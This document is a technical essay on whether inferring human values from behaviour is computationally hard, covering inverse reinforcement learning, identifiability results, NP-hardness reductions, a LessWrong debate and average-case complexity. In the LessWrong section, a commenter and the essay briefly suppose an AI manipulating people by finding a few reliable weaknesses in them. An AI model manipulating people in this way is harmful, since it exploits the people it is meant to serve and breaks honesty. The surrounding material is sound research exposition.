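# Whether inferring human values is hard on average or only in contrived worst cases

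## What inferring a person's values means as a computing problem

Preference inference means working out what a person values from a record of their behaviour in a known environment. Economists have practised a version of it since Paul Samuelson's work in the 1940s on revealed preference, which infers what people want from what they choose. Machine-learning researchers mostly call it inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal, written as a score, and searches for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas the inverse problem is to find the score from the behaviour.

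How accurately a person's values must be inferred depends on the use. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that someone who only wants a machine to imitate a demonstrator can tolerate a wrong guess about the demonstrator's aims, as long as it helps the imitation. An AI that acts on a person's values needs to get those values right, including in situations that the record of the person's behavior does not cover.

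A system that infers a person's values also needs to do so in a reasonable amount of time. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, can show that some versions of preference inference contain cases that almost certainly no fast method can solve. These results concern the worst case, and real people and environments may look nothing like it.

### The pieces, with a toy case

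The usual model of an environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a rule giving the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function, which gives each state or outcome a number for how much the person values it. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.) In preference inference, the observer knows everything except the reward function and has to infer it.

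Suppose a woman called Ana can be in one of four states: home, a street corner, a park or a café. At home she can stay or leave. Leaving takes her to the corner, where she can turn left to the park or right to the café. The outing ends when she reaches either one. The park is worth 1 to her, the café 0.2, and home and the corner 0.

A policy specifies what Ana would do in each state. She has two options in each of two places, so there are four possible policies. A planner is the procedure, rational or flawed, by which she turns values into actions. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi = p(R)$. Given Ana's reward function, a perfectly rational planner returns "leave, then turn left". A planner that includes a weakness for the smell of pastry returns "leave, then turn right" from the same reward function. The record of behaviour is a list of states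 and the actions she took in them, such as (home, leave), (corner, right). An instance of the problem consists of one environment and one record.

Suppose for the moment that the observer knows the planner. The exact form of preference inference is then:

- **Input:** an environment, a planner $p$, a class of allowed reward functions, and a record $(s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$.
- **Output:** an allowed reward function $R$ such that $p(R)$ picks action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ for every $i$, or the answer that none exists.

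The class of allowed functions matters. If it includes the function that is zero everywhere, every record fits, because that function gives a rational planner no reason to prefer one action to another.

There are two natural ways to relax this into an approximate form. We can accept a reward function that accounts for most of the record, say 95% of the entries, or one that would do the person little harm if somebody acted on it. The standard measure of harm is regret, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the policy actually followed, both measured by the person's true reward function. If an assistant sees Ana turn right, assumes she is rational, concludes that she prefers the café and drives her there every day, each trip has a regret of 0.8. If the park had been worth 0.21 to her, the same mistake would have had a regret of only 0.01 per trip, which would hardly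 matter.

An observer can check the fit to the record by running the planner, but checking the regret requires already knowing what Ana values.

### Polynomial time, NP-hardness and the worst case

Complexity theorists measure a method by how its running time grows with the length of the input. A method runs in polynomial time, the usual standard for "efficient", if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of that length. On an input of length $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^2$ steps needs 10,000 steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second.

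NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The exact form of preference inference is in NP as long as the planner runs quickly and the reward function has a short description, because a computer can check a proposed reward function by running the planner on it and comparing the result with the record. The speed condition can fail for a perfectly rational planner in a large environment, since rational planning may be slow. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard, in the worst case, as every problem in NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-hard problem would therefore give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

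Most theorists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, called P ≠ NP, has not been proved or disproved. The Simons Foundation's *Approximately Hard* (2011), a popular introduction, traces the question to 1971 and says it has shaped the field perhaps more than any other assertion.

The rest of the argument depends on the fact that NP-hardness is a worst-case property. A method solves a problem in polynomial time only if it handles every instance within the time limit. So if preference inference is NP-hard and P ≠ NP, every polynomial-time method fails on some instances. We can't infer from this which instances those are or how often they come up in practice. We also can't infer how long an instance of a given size takes, because NP-hardness concerns how running time grows with instance size. A method whose running time grows exponentially can still be fast enough at every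 size that matters in practice.

The length of the input also depends on how one writes down the environment. Ana's world fits in a short table. A house with fifty light switches has about a quadrillion states, but a list of the switches takes only a few lines. A method that is fast relative to the size of the full table of states would be far too slow relative to the size of the list.

### Too little information, too little computation

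Preference inference can fail because the data do not determine the answer, or because they do but nobody can compute it in time. In a properly set sudoku, the clues fix every cell, so solving it only takes computation. If half the clues are erased, many grids will fit, and a faster computer can list them sooner but cannot tell which one the setter had in mind. An answer that the data determine is called identifiable, and whether it is identifiable does not depend on computing power.

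Some failures of identifiability are harmless. Doubling all of Ana's numbers doesn't change which options she prefers. Other failures go away with more observation. If she never passes the café, the record contains no evidence about cafés, but watching her on other streets would provide some. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a third kind that is much worse. It arises when the observer treats the planner as unknown, as it always is with real people.

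They assume the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows the person's whole policy, so it can already predict every action and has nothing more to learn from watching. The task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function. Their first theorem is that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy. In Ana's case, this planner is "leave and turn right, whatever you want", which is compatible with her loving the café, hating it, or not caring about anything.

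Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that any policy the observer adopts on the person's behalf will, under some reward function, incur at least half of the greatest possible regret. In the toy case, if values run from −1 to 1 and the assistant must choose between park and café, the greatest possible regret is 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other way of choosing guarantees less.

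The obvious repair is to prefer simple explanations. A planner that ignores all desires looks like a cheat, and one might expect Occam's razor to get rid of it. It doesn't, and this is the paper's main result. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then exhibit three absurd explanations that fit any policy $\pi$:

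- a planner that always returns $\pi$, with a reward function that is zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward function that pays 1 for doing whatever $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else;
- a planner that greedily grabs the smallest immediate reward, with the negative of that reward function.

$K$ denotes complexity. If a planner $p$ and reward function $R$ explain the policy $\pi$, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$ for some small constant $c$. Each absurd pair is a short wrapper around the policy, so its complexity is at most $K(\pi) + c'$. The absurd pairs are therefore within $c + c'$ of the simplest possible explanation, and Occam's razor cannot rule them out.

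The fourth and most worrying construction flips both the true planner and the true reward function. Under it, Ana wants the opposite of what she really wants and pursues it in exactly the opposite of her real way. The two flips cancel, so her behaviour is the same, and the description is only a couple of minus signs longer. A preference for simpler explanations therefore cannot distinguish Ana's values from their negation.

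The paper acknowledges two weaknesses in the argument. First, Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to express the true explanation in a single character. The results therefore hold only for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. Second, the paper only conjectures that the true explanation is distinctly more complex than the absurd ones, on the grounds that a real account of human bias must include a great deal of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, digits from people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full planner for a human being would have to reproduce that effect and all others like it. The conjecture seems plausible, but the sign-flip is a serious problem even without it.

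More computing power would not help with any of this. The observer in the theorem already has the complete policy and can compare explanations by their Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general, yet the explanations still tie. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried measures of complexity that count running time as well as program length, and the absurd pairs did about as well as before.

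Assumptions about how people reason or what they tend to want can help. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and point out that humans must share many of them, since people routinely judge one another's wishes and often agree. Evidence about the inner workings of the planner might also help. In their poker example, Alice has a full house with two kings in her hand. Only an unlikely pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting as if he had it. She calls. She may want the money and be going by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be going by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her action fits both. Someone who could see whether the procedure in her head uses the cards or Bob's manner could tell which reward function she has, provided the parts of that procedure mean what they appear to mean.

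Complexity theory becomes relevant once someone has made such assumptions. Given a planner, or a limited family of planners, the record may narrow the reward functions down to a few that differ only in unimportant ways, and it then makes sense to ask how long it takes to find one of them. Even then, as Skalse and Abate stress, several reward functions usually remain, and the assumed planner will never exactly match a human one. A fast algorithm would solve neither problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also doesn't establish whether the search, under good assumptions, is quick or impractically long.

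### The exchange on LessWrong

A user called 27chaos raised much the same question, whether hard cases are typical or contrived, in a post on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk. The post was titled *The Unique Games Conjecture and FAI*, where "FAI" stands for friendly AI, the site's phrase for an AI that reliably does well by human beings. 27chaos disclaimed any expertise in computer science. The post was online by 3 February 2015, when a comment elsewhere linked to it.

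The Unique Games Conjecture, proposed by Subhash Khot, concerns networks of points and links in which each point must be given one of $k$ colours. Each link has a rule, and for any colour at one end, exactly one colour at the other end satisfies it. If some colouring satisfies all the rules, it is easy to find by trying each colour on one point and following the rules outward. Khot conjectured that the problem is much harder when a few rules must be broken. For some number of colours, it would be NP-hard even to tell networks in which a colouring can satisfy 99% of the rules from networks in which no colouring satisfies more than 1%. (Khot (2014), in *Hardness of Approximation*, states the conjecture in terms of equations modulo a number $p$.) The conjecture therefore rules out a fast method that gets anywhere near a perfect solution in every case.

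27chaos read about this in the Simons Foundation article and found it alarming. Matter and energy are finite, so no AI can satisfy human values completely, and it has to satisfy them as well as possible. Human values are also numerous, vague and in conflict with one another. To 27chaos, this seemed like a worse version of the colouring problem, and if the colouring problem is hard to approximate, human values might be too. 27chaos conceded that not every instance of such a problem is hard, and that friendly AI might still be possible.

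As another commenter pointed out, the worry was about satisfying values that somebody has already written down, which is a different task from inferring them. In both cases, though, the argument leaps from a theorem about a general class of problems to a conclusion about the one instance that matters.

The sharpest reply to that inference raised three objections. First, nobody had given a reason to think that satisfying human values falls into one of the hard classes. Second, nobody chose human values adversarially with this problem in mind, so there was no reason to expect a worst case. Third, there was little evidence for the conjecture itself. The third objection was fair at the time, as Aaronson's *Subhash Khot's prizewinning research* found no consensus among experts. It no longer holds, because OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the conjecture on 6 October 2026, with a certificate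 for the proof-checking program Lean, as *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reported the next day. The proof doesn't affect the second objection, because the theorem, like the conjecture, concerns worst cases.

The user 27chaos accepted that human values were unlikely to be the worst case but asked how likely they were to be the best case. Another user, JoshuaZ, made the stronger argument that hardness of approximation, together with other, more widely believed conjectures, suggests that the average instance of many of these problems is almost as hard as the hardest. If that is right, inferring human values may be hard even though no adversary designed them to be.

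When pressed for details, JoshuaZ said that this was at the limit of what he knew, that making the claim precise was an open problem, and that the reasons for believing it were "essentially empirical". He added that it is possible to build NP-complete problems (the NP-hard problems that themselves lie in NP) on which most random instances are easy, but the number of hard instances must still grow faster than any polynomial in the input length. Otherwise one could store the answers to the hard ones in a table of manageable size, which theorists strongly doubt. This is true, but even a very large number of hard instances can be a tiny fraction of the total. There are about $10^{30}$ inputs of 100 bits, so if $10^{20}$ of them were hard, the chance of meeting a hard one at random would be roughly one in ten billion.

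The objector read the research JoshuaZ had in mind as showing only that people can deliberately generate hard random instances, not that a typical instance is hard. He argued that a real-world problem would not come from a random distribution chosen for its difficulty, and would probably have extra structure that a method could exploit. His example was the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities, which is much easier to approximate when the distances behave like real distances. Someone else said more bluntly that worst-case complexity is an unreliable guide to practical difficulty, and that a vague resemblance to a colouring problem proves nothing about the instances people care about.

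One commenter wondered whether it would be so bad if inferring values were hard. If human desires are too complex to predict, the commenter argued, an AI will struggle to manipulate people as well as to serve them, and it would take unusually bad luck for manipulation to be easy while serving people was infeasible. That may be right, but an AI may need to find only one or two reliable weaknesses to manipulate someone, and looking after their interests takes much more.

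Neither JoshuaZ nor his opponent stated a probability distribution over instances, and without one, "average" and "typical" have no definite meaning. The same problem can be easy on nearly all inputs drawn from one distribution and hard on nearly all inputs drawn from another.

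## How the worst cases are built

Some versions of preference inference are easy. If the observer has a complete list of the environment's states and knows what a perfectly rational person does in each one, a standard method finds, in polynomial time, reward functions that fit this behavior. Hard cases need some added complication, and theorists have tried environments too big to list, people who can't see everything that bears on their choice, people with more than one motive, and groups whose interests depend on one another in ways the observer doesn't know.

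### When the environment fits in a table

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell worked out exactly which reward functions make a given policy optimal. Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, restate the condition with a short proof. It uses a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1 by which a reward shrinks for every step the person has to wait for it. Let $T_\pi$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy $\pi$, and $T_a$ the same table for someone who takes action $a$ everywhere. Let $R_\pi$ and $R_a$ list the rewards she gets in each state in the two cases. Then $\pi$ is optimal if and only if, for every action $a$ and in every state,

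$$R_\pi - R_a + \gamma\,(T_\pi - T_a)(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi \;\ge\; 0 .$$

The term $(I-\gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R_\pi$ is the total discounted reward she can expect from each state if she follows $\pi$. So the inequality holds when taking action $a$ once and then going back to $\pi$ never gives her a higher expected total than following $\pi$ throughout.

The inequalities are linear because the rewards are the only unknowns, and the formula multiplies them by known numbers and adds the results. Linear programming, the standard technique for finding the best point that satisfies a set of linear inequalities, takes polynomial time. The problem also needs few inequalities. An environment with 100 states and two actions has $2^{100}$ policies, but 100 inequalities are enough, because a policy is optimal if no single change of action improves it.

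Take Ana again, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose she is perfectly rational, so that she leaves home and turns left to the park. Her rewards depend only on where she is, so $R_\pi$ and $R_a$ cancel and two conditions remain:

$$\text{park} \ge \text{café}, \qquad \text{home} \le 0.1\,\text{corner} + 0.09\,\text{park}.$$

Her true values (park 1, café 0.2, home and corner 0) satisfy both, but so do infinitely many other reward functions, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell choose among them by looking for rewards that make every detour lose as much reward as possible, with a penalty on large numbers. If all values must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty is half the sum of their sizes, the program returns park 1, corner 0, café −1 and home −1. These values fit Ana's behaviour perfectly and are quick to compute. But they are wrong about the café, which she mildly likes, because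 her true values aren't identifiable from her behaviour.

The linear form doesn't require perfect rationality. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) let the observer watch several imperfect people, provided the observer is given a limit on how far each one falls short of the best possible result. Each limit adds a linear condition, so adding people can only narrow the set of reward functions that fit. If Ana turns right because of the pastry, and the observer knows that her outings fall at most 0.8 short of the best one, the condition (ignoring the discount) is park − café ≤ 0.8. Her true values just meet it. But a limit set too low excludes the true reward function, and the observer can't determine the right limit from behaviour alone.

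In practice the observer also has to learn the environment and the policy from samples. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out how many it needs. Since the zero reward always fits, they set the harder goal of recovering the whole set of reward functions that fit. Every one of them has the form

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \mathbb{E}\,[V(s')\mid s,a] - A(s,a),$$

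where $s'$ is the next state, $V$ is any assignment of values to states (it may change from step to step), and $A$ is a penalty of zero or more that applies only to actions the person never takes. An observer that has estimated the transition probabilities and the person's habits therefore has an estimate of the whole set.

Ignoring logarithms, and for small errors, Zhao and colleagues' method needs about $H^3S^2/\varepsilon^2$ recorded episodes of the person's own behaviour, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $\varepsilon$ the error allowed. That guarantee covers only the value of her own behaviour. An observer that can explore the environment and ask what she would do along the way needs about $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, and its guarantee covers every policy at once. Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower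 bound of order $H^3SA\min\{S,A\}/\varepsilon^2$, so no such observer can do much better. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had found closely matching upper and lower bounds for an observer with a simulator of the environment. The running time of Zhao and colleagues' method is polynomial too, so in this setting inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than standard reinforcement learning.

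All of these bounds are polynomial in $S$, the number of states, but $S$ can be very large. For the house with fifty light switches, $S$ is about $10^{15}$ and $S^2$ is about $10^{30}$.

### Choices from a list nobody can write out

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists as one of the field's central challenges that computation grows disproportionately with the size of the problem. This describes existing methods. Showing that no fast method exists requires a proof that the problem is hard relative to the short description of the environment.

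Bulut and Ralphs (2021), in *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization*, did this for choices under constraints where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as packing a suitcase. Suppose a traveller has fifty items and a weight limit, and the observer knows the weights and sees what she packed. If she packed perfectly, the values $d$ she puts on the items satisfy $d\cdot x \le d\cdot x^0$ for every other selection $x$ within the limit, where $x^0$ is the selection she made. These inequalities are linear, as before, but there may be up to $2^{50}$ of them, and checking small changes is no longer enough. For example, suppose the limit is 10 kg and she has packed a 6 kg item worth 7, leaving behind two 5 kg items worth 5 each. Nothing more fits, and swapping the packed item for either of the others makes her worse off, but swapping it for both makes her better off.

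Formally, they start from a rough guess at her values and ask whether some set of values within a given distance of it makes her selection the best one. They prove that this problem is coNP-complete. The class coNP mirrors NP. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is no, but probably not a proof that the answer is yes. A single better suitcase shows that she didn't pack optimally for a given set of values, but showing that she did requires ruling out every alternative.

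The same paper shows that inference is hard in these cases because planning is hard. Suppose the observer has a helper that instantly solves the forward problem of finding the best suitcase for any given values. The observer can then guess some values, ask for the best suitcase, and compare it with the real one. If the helper's suitcase is better, the comparison gives a new inequality, and the observer guesses again. Bulut and Ralphs prove that, with such a helper, inferring the values takes polynomial time under two common measures of distance. They also cite an older theorem by Ahuja and Orlin that the inverse problem is easy whenever the forward problem is. The suitcase is a fairly mild example, since fast methods exist for its inverse problem as long as the numbers involved are small.

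Partial observation causes similar trouble. Suppose Ana can't see from the corner whether the café is open. Her choice then depends on how likely she thinks it is to be open, so her policy has to specify an action for each of infinitely many degrees of belief. Choi and Kim show that the conditions on the reward function are still linear, but there is now one for every belief and every rival policy. They trace the difficulty to the same source as the difficulty of planning under partial observation. This doesn't prove that the inverse problem is hard, because an infinite list of inequalities sometimes follows from a short list.

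Choi and Kim look for a short list of comparisons by assuming that the person's policy is a flowchart, in which each box gives an action and each possible observation leads to another box. With ten boxes, five actions and ten possible observations, there are 500 billion ways to change the flowchart by one step. If the flowchart uses every action, a theorem from the planning literature cuts the comparisons to at most 1,000 new boxes. Choi and Kim then test those comparisons only at a sample of beliefs, so their method can accept a reward function under which the person's policy isn't the best.

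### A coffee machine with switches

The following reduction is an illustration. It turns a famous hard problem into a question about what somebody wants.

A coffee machine has $n$ switches and a start button, and it gives coffee only if the switches satisfy a logical formula printed on the front. With three switches, the formula might be

(1 on or 2 on) and (1 off or 3 on) and (2 off or 3 off).

Turning on switches 1 and 3 and leaving 2 off satisfies it. If the manufacturer adds two more brackets, (1 off or 2 on) and (1 on or 3 on), no setting produces coffee. When each bracket contains three conditions instead of two, deciding whether any setting works is the problem 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

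The compact description is essential because, if the settings were listed in a full table, a method could try them all in time polynomial in the table's length. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) similarly warns that a designer can encode an NP-complete problem in a game's compact description unless some assumption prevents it.

Suppose Beth comes to the machine. Coffee is worth 1 to her if she wants it and 0 if she doesn't, and the effort of pressing the button reduces her payoff by 0.01. She is perfectly rational, so she knows as soon as she sees the machine whether some setting works and which one. Before she arrives, the observer assigns a probability of 1/2 to her wanting coffee. She looks at the machine and walks away.

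If she doesn't want coffee, she is certain to leave. Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$P(\text{wants}\mid\text{leaves}) = \frac{P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{wants})}{P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{wants}) + 1}.$$

When the formula is satisfiable, Beth would have made coffee if she wanted it, so $P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{wants}) = 0$ and the answer is 0. When it is unsatisfiable, she leaves whether or not she wants coffee, so $P(\text{leaves}\mid\text{wants}) = 1$ and the answer stays at the prior of 1/2.

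Any estimate with an error below 1/4 separates the two cases. So someone with a fast method for estimating Beth's wishes could use it to solve 3-SAT. They would imagine a machine with the formula printed on it and a perfectly rational person walking away from it, then run the method and check whether the estimate is below 1/4. This takes hardly longer than copying out the formula. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method gives even a rough estimate on every machine.

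Finding a reward function that fits is trivial here, because "Beth doesn't want coffee" fits every formula. It is hard to find out whether "Beth wants coffee" also fits, which it does only if every setting fails, the same pattern as in the suitcase problem. The answer can change what an assistant should do. Suppose it could fetch Beth a coffee from elsewhere, with a penalty of 0.25. It should go if the formula is unsatisfiable, since the expected benefit is 0.5, and stay if the formula is satisfiable, since the benefit is 0. The wrong choice loses 0.25 on average in either case.

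The construction works only because Beth can search better than the observer. Suppose instead that she is an ordinary person who fiddles with the switches for five minutes and gives up. If she wants coffee, she finds a working setting with some probability $q$, and the chance that she wants coffee given that she left without any is

$$\frac{1-q}{2-q}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ this is about 0.47, barely below the observer's initial 0.5, so her leaving is weak evidence. The observer can estimate $q$ by repeatedly simulating five minutes of fiddling, without determining whether the formula is satisfiable. If she does find a setting that works, the observer can see it on the switches and doesn't need to search for one. Even if a friend had told her the right setting, an observer who knew about the friend could skip the hard step, because a formula with a known solution is satisfiable.

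The same goes for the suitcase. If a traveller packs items in order of value per kilo and stops when the next one doesn't fit, every packed item is worth at least as much per kilo as every item left behind. For fifty items, that gives the observer at most 625 linear inequalities, which are easy to solve. But the observer has to know that she packs this way. An observer that wrongly assumed she packed perfectly would face the harder problem and probably get the wrong answer.

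This reply covers hardness that comes from the person's planning, but it doesn't show that inference is easy whenever people are limited. Simulating Beth takes little computation because there are only two hypotheses to test, but a person's values may have many parts, and they can be hard to infer even from behaviour that is easy to produce.

### One person, several motives

Economists have built hard cases in a simpler setting, where nobody needs to search well. A person picks from menus, and an observer tries to explain the picks by a ranking. In *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, Demuynck (2010) gives Luce and Raiffa's example of a diner who chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak tartare, but chooses steak tartare when frogs' legs are also on the menu. Frogs' legs are difficult to prepare, so their presence suggests a good chef, and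 he wants raw steak only from a good chef. His behaviour is sensible, but no single ranking of the dishes fits it. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed explaining such behaviour with several rankings, called rationales, so that each chosen dish ranks above the rest of its menu in at least one of them. They look for the smallest number of rankings that works, to keep the explanation from becoming empty.

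If one ranking is enough to explain a person's choices, finding it is easy. *On the Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes a method that works when the record covers every possible menu. The method puts the person's choice from the full menu at the top of the ranking, removes that dish, ranks her choice from the remaining dishes next, and continues. With $n$ dishes, this takes at most $n$ rounds.

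They then prove that, for an arbitrary record, deciding whether a given number of rankings suffices is NP-complete. The proof starts from a known NP-complete problem, deciding whether the points in a network can be divided into at most $K$ groups so that any two points in the same group are linked. To turn a network into a diner, they create a dish and a menu for each point. The menu contains the point's own dish, the dishes of all the points it isn't linked to, and a decoy dish that appears on no other menu. The diner always picks the point's own dish.

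If two points aren't linked, each one's dish is on the other's menu, so the diner prefers the first dish to the second on one menu and the second to the first on the other. One ranking can't explain both choices. Choices at linked points don't clash. A group of choices therefore fits a single ranking exactly when all its points are linked to one another, and the smallest number of rankings equals the smallest number of such groups needed to include every point. In a square with links along its four sides, for example, opposite corners clash, and two rankings explain all four choices.

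On each occasion, the diner in this construction simply picks the best dish according to whichever ranking applies. The observer's task is hard because the observer doesn't know which ranking applied when, and has to sort the choices into groups before it can infer a ranking from any group. Demuynck strengthened the result by showing that the problem is NP-complete even for two rankings, so a person with only two motives can produce a hard case.

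Apesteguia and Ballester show that finding the smallest set of rankings takes only slightly more than polynomial time if the record covers every possible menu and the person always picks exactly one dish. But such a record is enormous, since fifteen dishes make more than 32,000 menus, which Demuynck considers far beyond any practical relevance. Structure in the behaviour helps more. Apesteguia and Ballester also show that the problem is tractable when people draw up a shortlist with one criterion and then pick from it with another, as some may do. But Demuynck proves that if people apply three or more criteria one after another, even deciding whether a record fits such a procedure is NP-complete.

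### Several people at once

Kuleshov and Schrijvers (2016) studied inference when people respond to one another, and proved in *Inverse Game Theory* that "rationalizing an equilibrium is computationally easier than computing it". Finding a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone chooses independently and nobody gains by changing their own choice alone, is hard even for two players. A group of 30 people with two options each has about a billion possible outcomes.

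Kuleshov and Schrijvers assume that the observer knows the equilibrium and the structure of the game, that is, which features of the outcome each person's payoff can depend on. An equilibrium only requires that no one would gain by switching alone. For the group of 30, that gives 60 linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs, one for each person and each possible switch from one option to the other. Each inequality sums over a huge number of outcomes, but they show how to compute these sums quickly for most of the compactly described games in the literature, including drivers choosing routes through traffic and people scheduling jobs on shared machines. So inference doesn't always inherit the difficulty of the forward problem. It did with the suitcase because a perfect suitcase has to beat every alternative, not just a few as an equilibrium does.

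Researchers sometimes overlook this gap. In a quantal response equilibrium, people choose better options more often but not always. Computing one is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, and *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) concludes from this that inferring payoffs from one is generally intractable. That doesn't follow, because an observer who knows the choice probabilities can usually write linear equations for the payoffs. In the usual version of the model, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' probabilities is proportional to the difference in their expected payoffs. The difficulty arises for methods that recompute the equilibrium for every candidate set of payoffs.

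The problem becomes NP-hard when the structure of the game is also unknown, which Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove by another reduction from 3-SAT. Each variable in the formula becomes a person with two options, "true" and "false", and a bystander is added who has only one option. Each bracket becomes a separate game between the bystander and the three people whose variables appear in it. Exactly one of the three is sensitive to the bystander's presence, and the observer doesn't know which. Each of the three plays the option that would satisfy the bracket, which is "true" if their variable appears plainly and "false" if it appears negated.

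The remaining choices in the record force everyone to be indifferent between their two options when the bystander doesn't affect them. The proof also assumes that nobody is indifferent in every situation, so each person must strictly prefer one option when the bystander does affect them, and that preference must be the same in every game. If the observer's explanation has the bystander affect someone both in a game where they play "true" and in one where they play "false", no payoffs fit. To explain the whole record, the observer must pick one person from each bracket without such a contradiction, which amounts to finding a setting of the variables that satisfies the formula.

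Each person in these games has at most two options and solves nothing difficult, so weakening the people, which removed the hard step from the coffee machine, would not help here. Both problems would become easy if the observer could find out who is sensitive to the bystander in each game, or which ranking the diner had in mind at each meal, because it would no longer have to search.

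## What it means for a problem to be hard on average

Complexity theorists make "average" precise by pairing a computational problem with a probability distribution over its instances of each size. This pair is called a distributional problem. For preference inference, the distribution would have to cover both the environments people live in and the records of their behaviour there.

The 3-colouring problem, for example, is to decide whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that linked points always differ. It is NP-complete, yet Goldreich points out in *Average Case Complexity, Revisited* that it is trivial on uniformly random networks, where a coin toss decides whether each pair of points has a link. A method that always answers "no" is almost always right on these networks, because four points that all link to one another need four colours, and a random network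 of just 20 points contains about 76 such groups on average.

A method that is fast on a mathematically convenient distribution may be slow on real cases. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, adds that the distributions people meet in practice are often hard to characterise. He wanted a theory that compares how hard problems are, not how fast particular methods run. Leonid Levin had laid the foundations for such a theory in 1984.

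### Why expected running time won't do

The obvious definition is that a method is fast on average if its expected running time is polynomial. Suppose a method takes $n$ steps on inputs of length $n$, except on a share $2^{-n}$ of them, where it takes $2^n$ steps. Its expected time is

$$(1-2^{-n})\,n + 2^{-n}\cdot 2^n \approx n+1,$$

or about 101 steps for $n=100$. Now move the method to a simpler kind of computer, on which every run takes the square of the original number of steps. Worst-case theory ignores a slowdown of this kind, because the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. But the expected time becomes

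$$(1-2^{-n})\,n^2 + 2^{-n}\cdot 4^n \approx n^2+2^n,$$

which is about $10^{30}$ steps for $n=100$. The chance of meeting a slow input is still less than one in $10^{30}$, and all other inputs take only 10,000 steps. By this definition, though, an efficient method has become a hopeless one.

If the median running time is polynomial, it stays polynomial when every running time is squared, but the median is too lenient a measure. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, describe a method that takes about $n^2$ steps on two-thirds of the inputs and $2^n$ on the rest. Its median running time is polynomial, but a method for inferring values that behaved this way would not finish in practice for a third of people. Using the 99th percentile instead of the median would still mean choosing an arbitrary cutoff.

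Levin's solution was to let a method be slow on some inputs as long as slower inputs are correspondingly rarer. In the form that Bogdanov and Trevisan use, a method runs in polynomial time on average if there are a polynomial $p$ and a number $\varepsilon>0$ such that, for every input length $n$ and every time $T$,

$$\Pr[\text{running time}\ge T]\;\le\;\frac{p(n)}{T^{\varepsilon}} .$$

If $\varepsilon = 1/2$, for example, the permitted share of inputs falls by a factor of 10 whenever $T$ grows by a factor of 100. Levin's equivalent version requires that, for some $\varepsilon>0$, the running time raised to the power $\varepsilon$ has an expected value at most proportional to $n$.

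This repairs the example, because with $\varepsilon=1/2$ the square root of the squared method's running time is the original running time, whose expected value is $n+1$. In general, raising the running time to the power $k$ only requires dividing $\varepsilon$ by $k$. The method with the good median fails the test, because at $T=2^n$ the condition would require $1/3 \le p(n)/2^{\varepsilon n}$, and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero whatever $p$ and $\varepsilon$ are.

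The definition also fits the common practice of stopping a slow program after a while. Someone who can accept getting no answer on a share $\delta$ of inputs can set a time limit of $(p(n)/\delta)^{1/\varepsilon}$ steps. With $\varepsilon=1/2$, making failures 100 times rarer means raising the limit by a factor of 10,000. That may be a long time to wait, but the limit is still polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$.

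### Giving up and getting it wrong

A method with a time limit sometimes gives up, but every answer it returns is correct. A weaker standard also allows unflagged wrong answers on a small share of inputs. Always answering "no" to 3-colouring meets only the weaker standard on random networks, because this method cannot recognise the rare network that can be coloured with three colours.

Any method that sometimes gives up can meet the weaker standard, which allows errors, by guessing instead. Impagliazzo left the converse as an open question. If every NP problem is easy on average for methods that may err, is every NP problem also easy on average for methods that may give up but never err? Goldreich prefers the weaker standard because he thinks anyone willing to ignore rare inputs should ignore them entirely.

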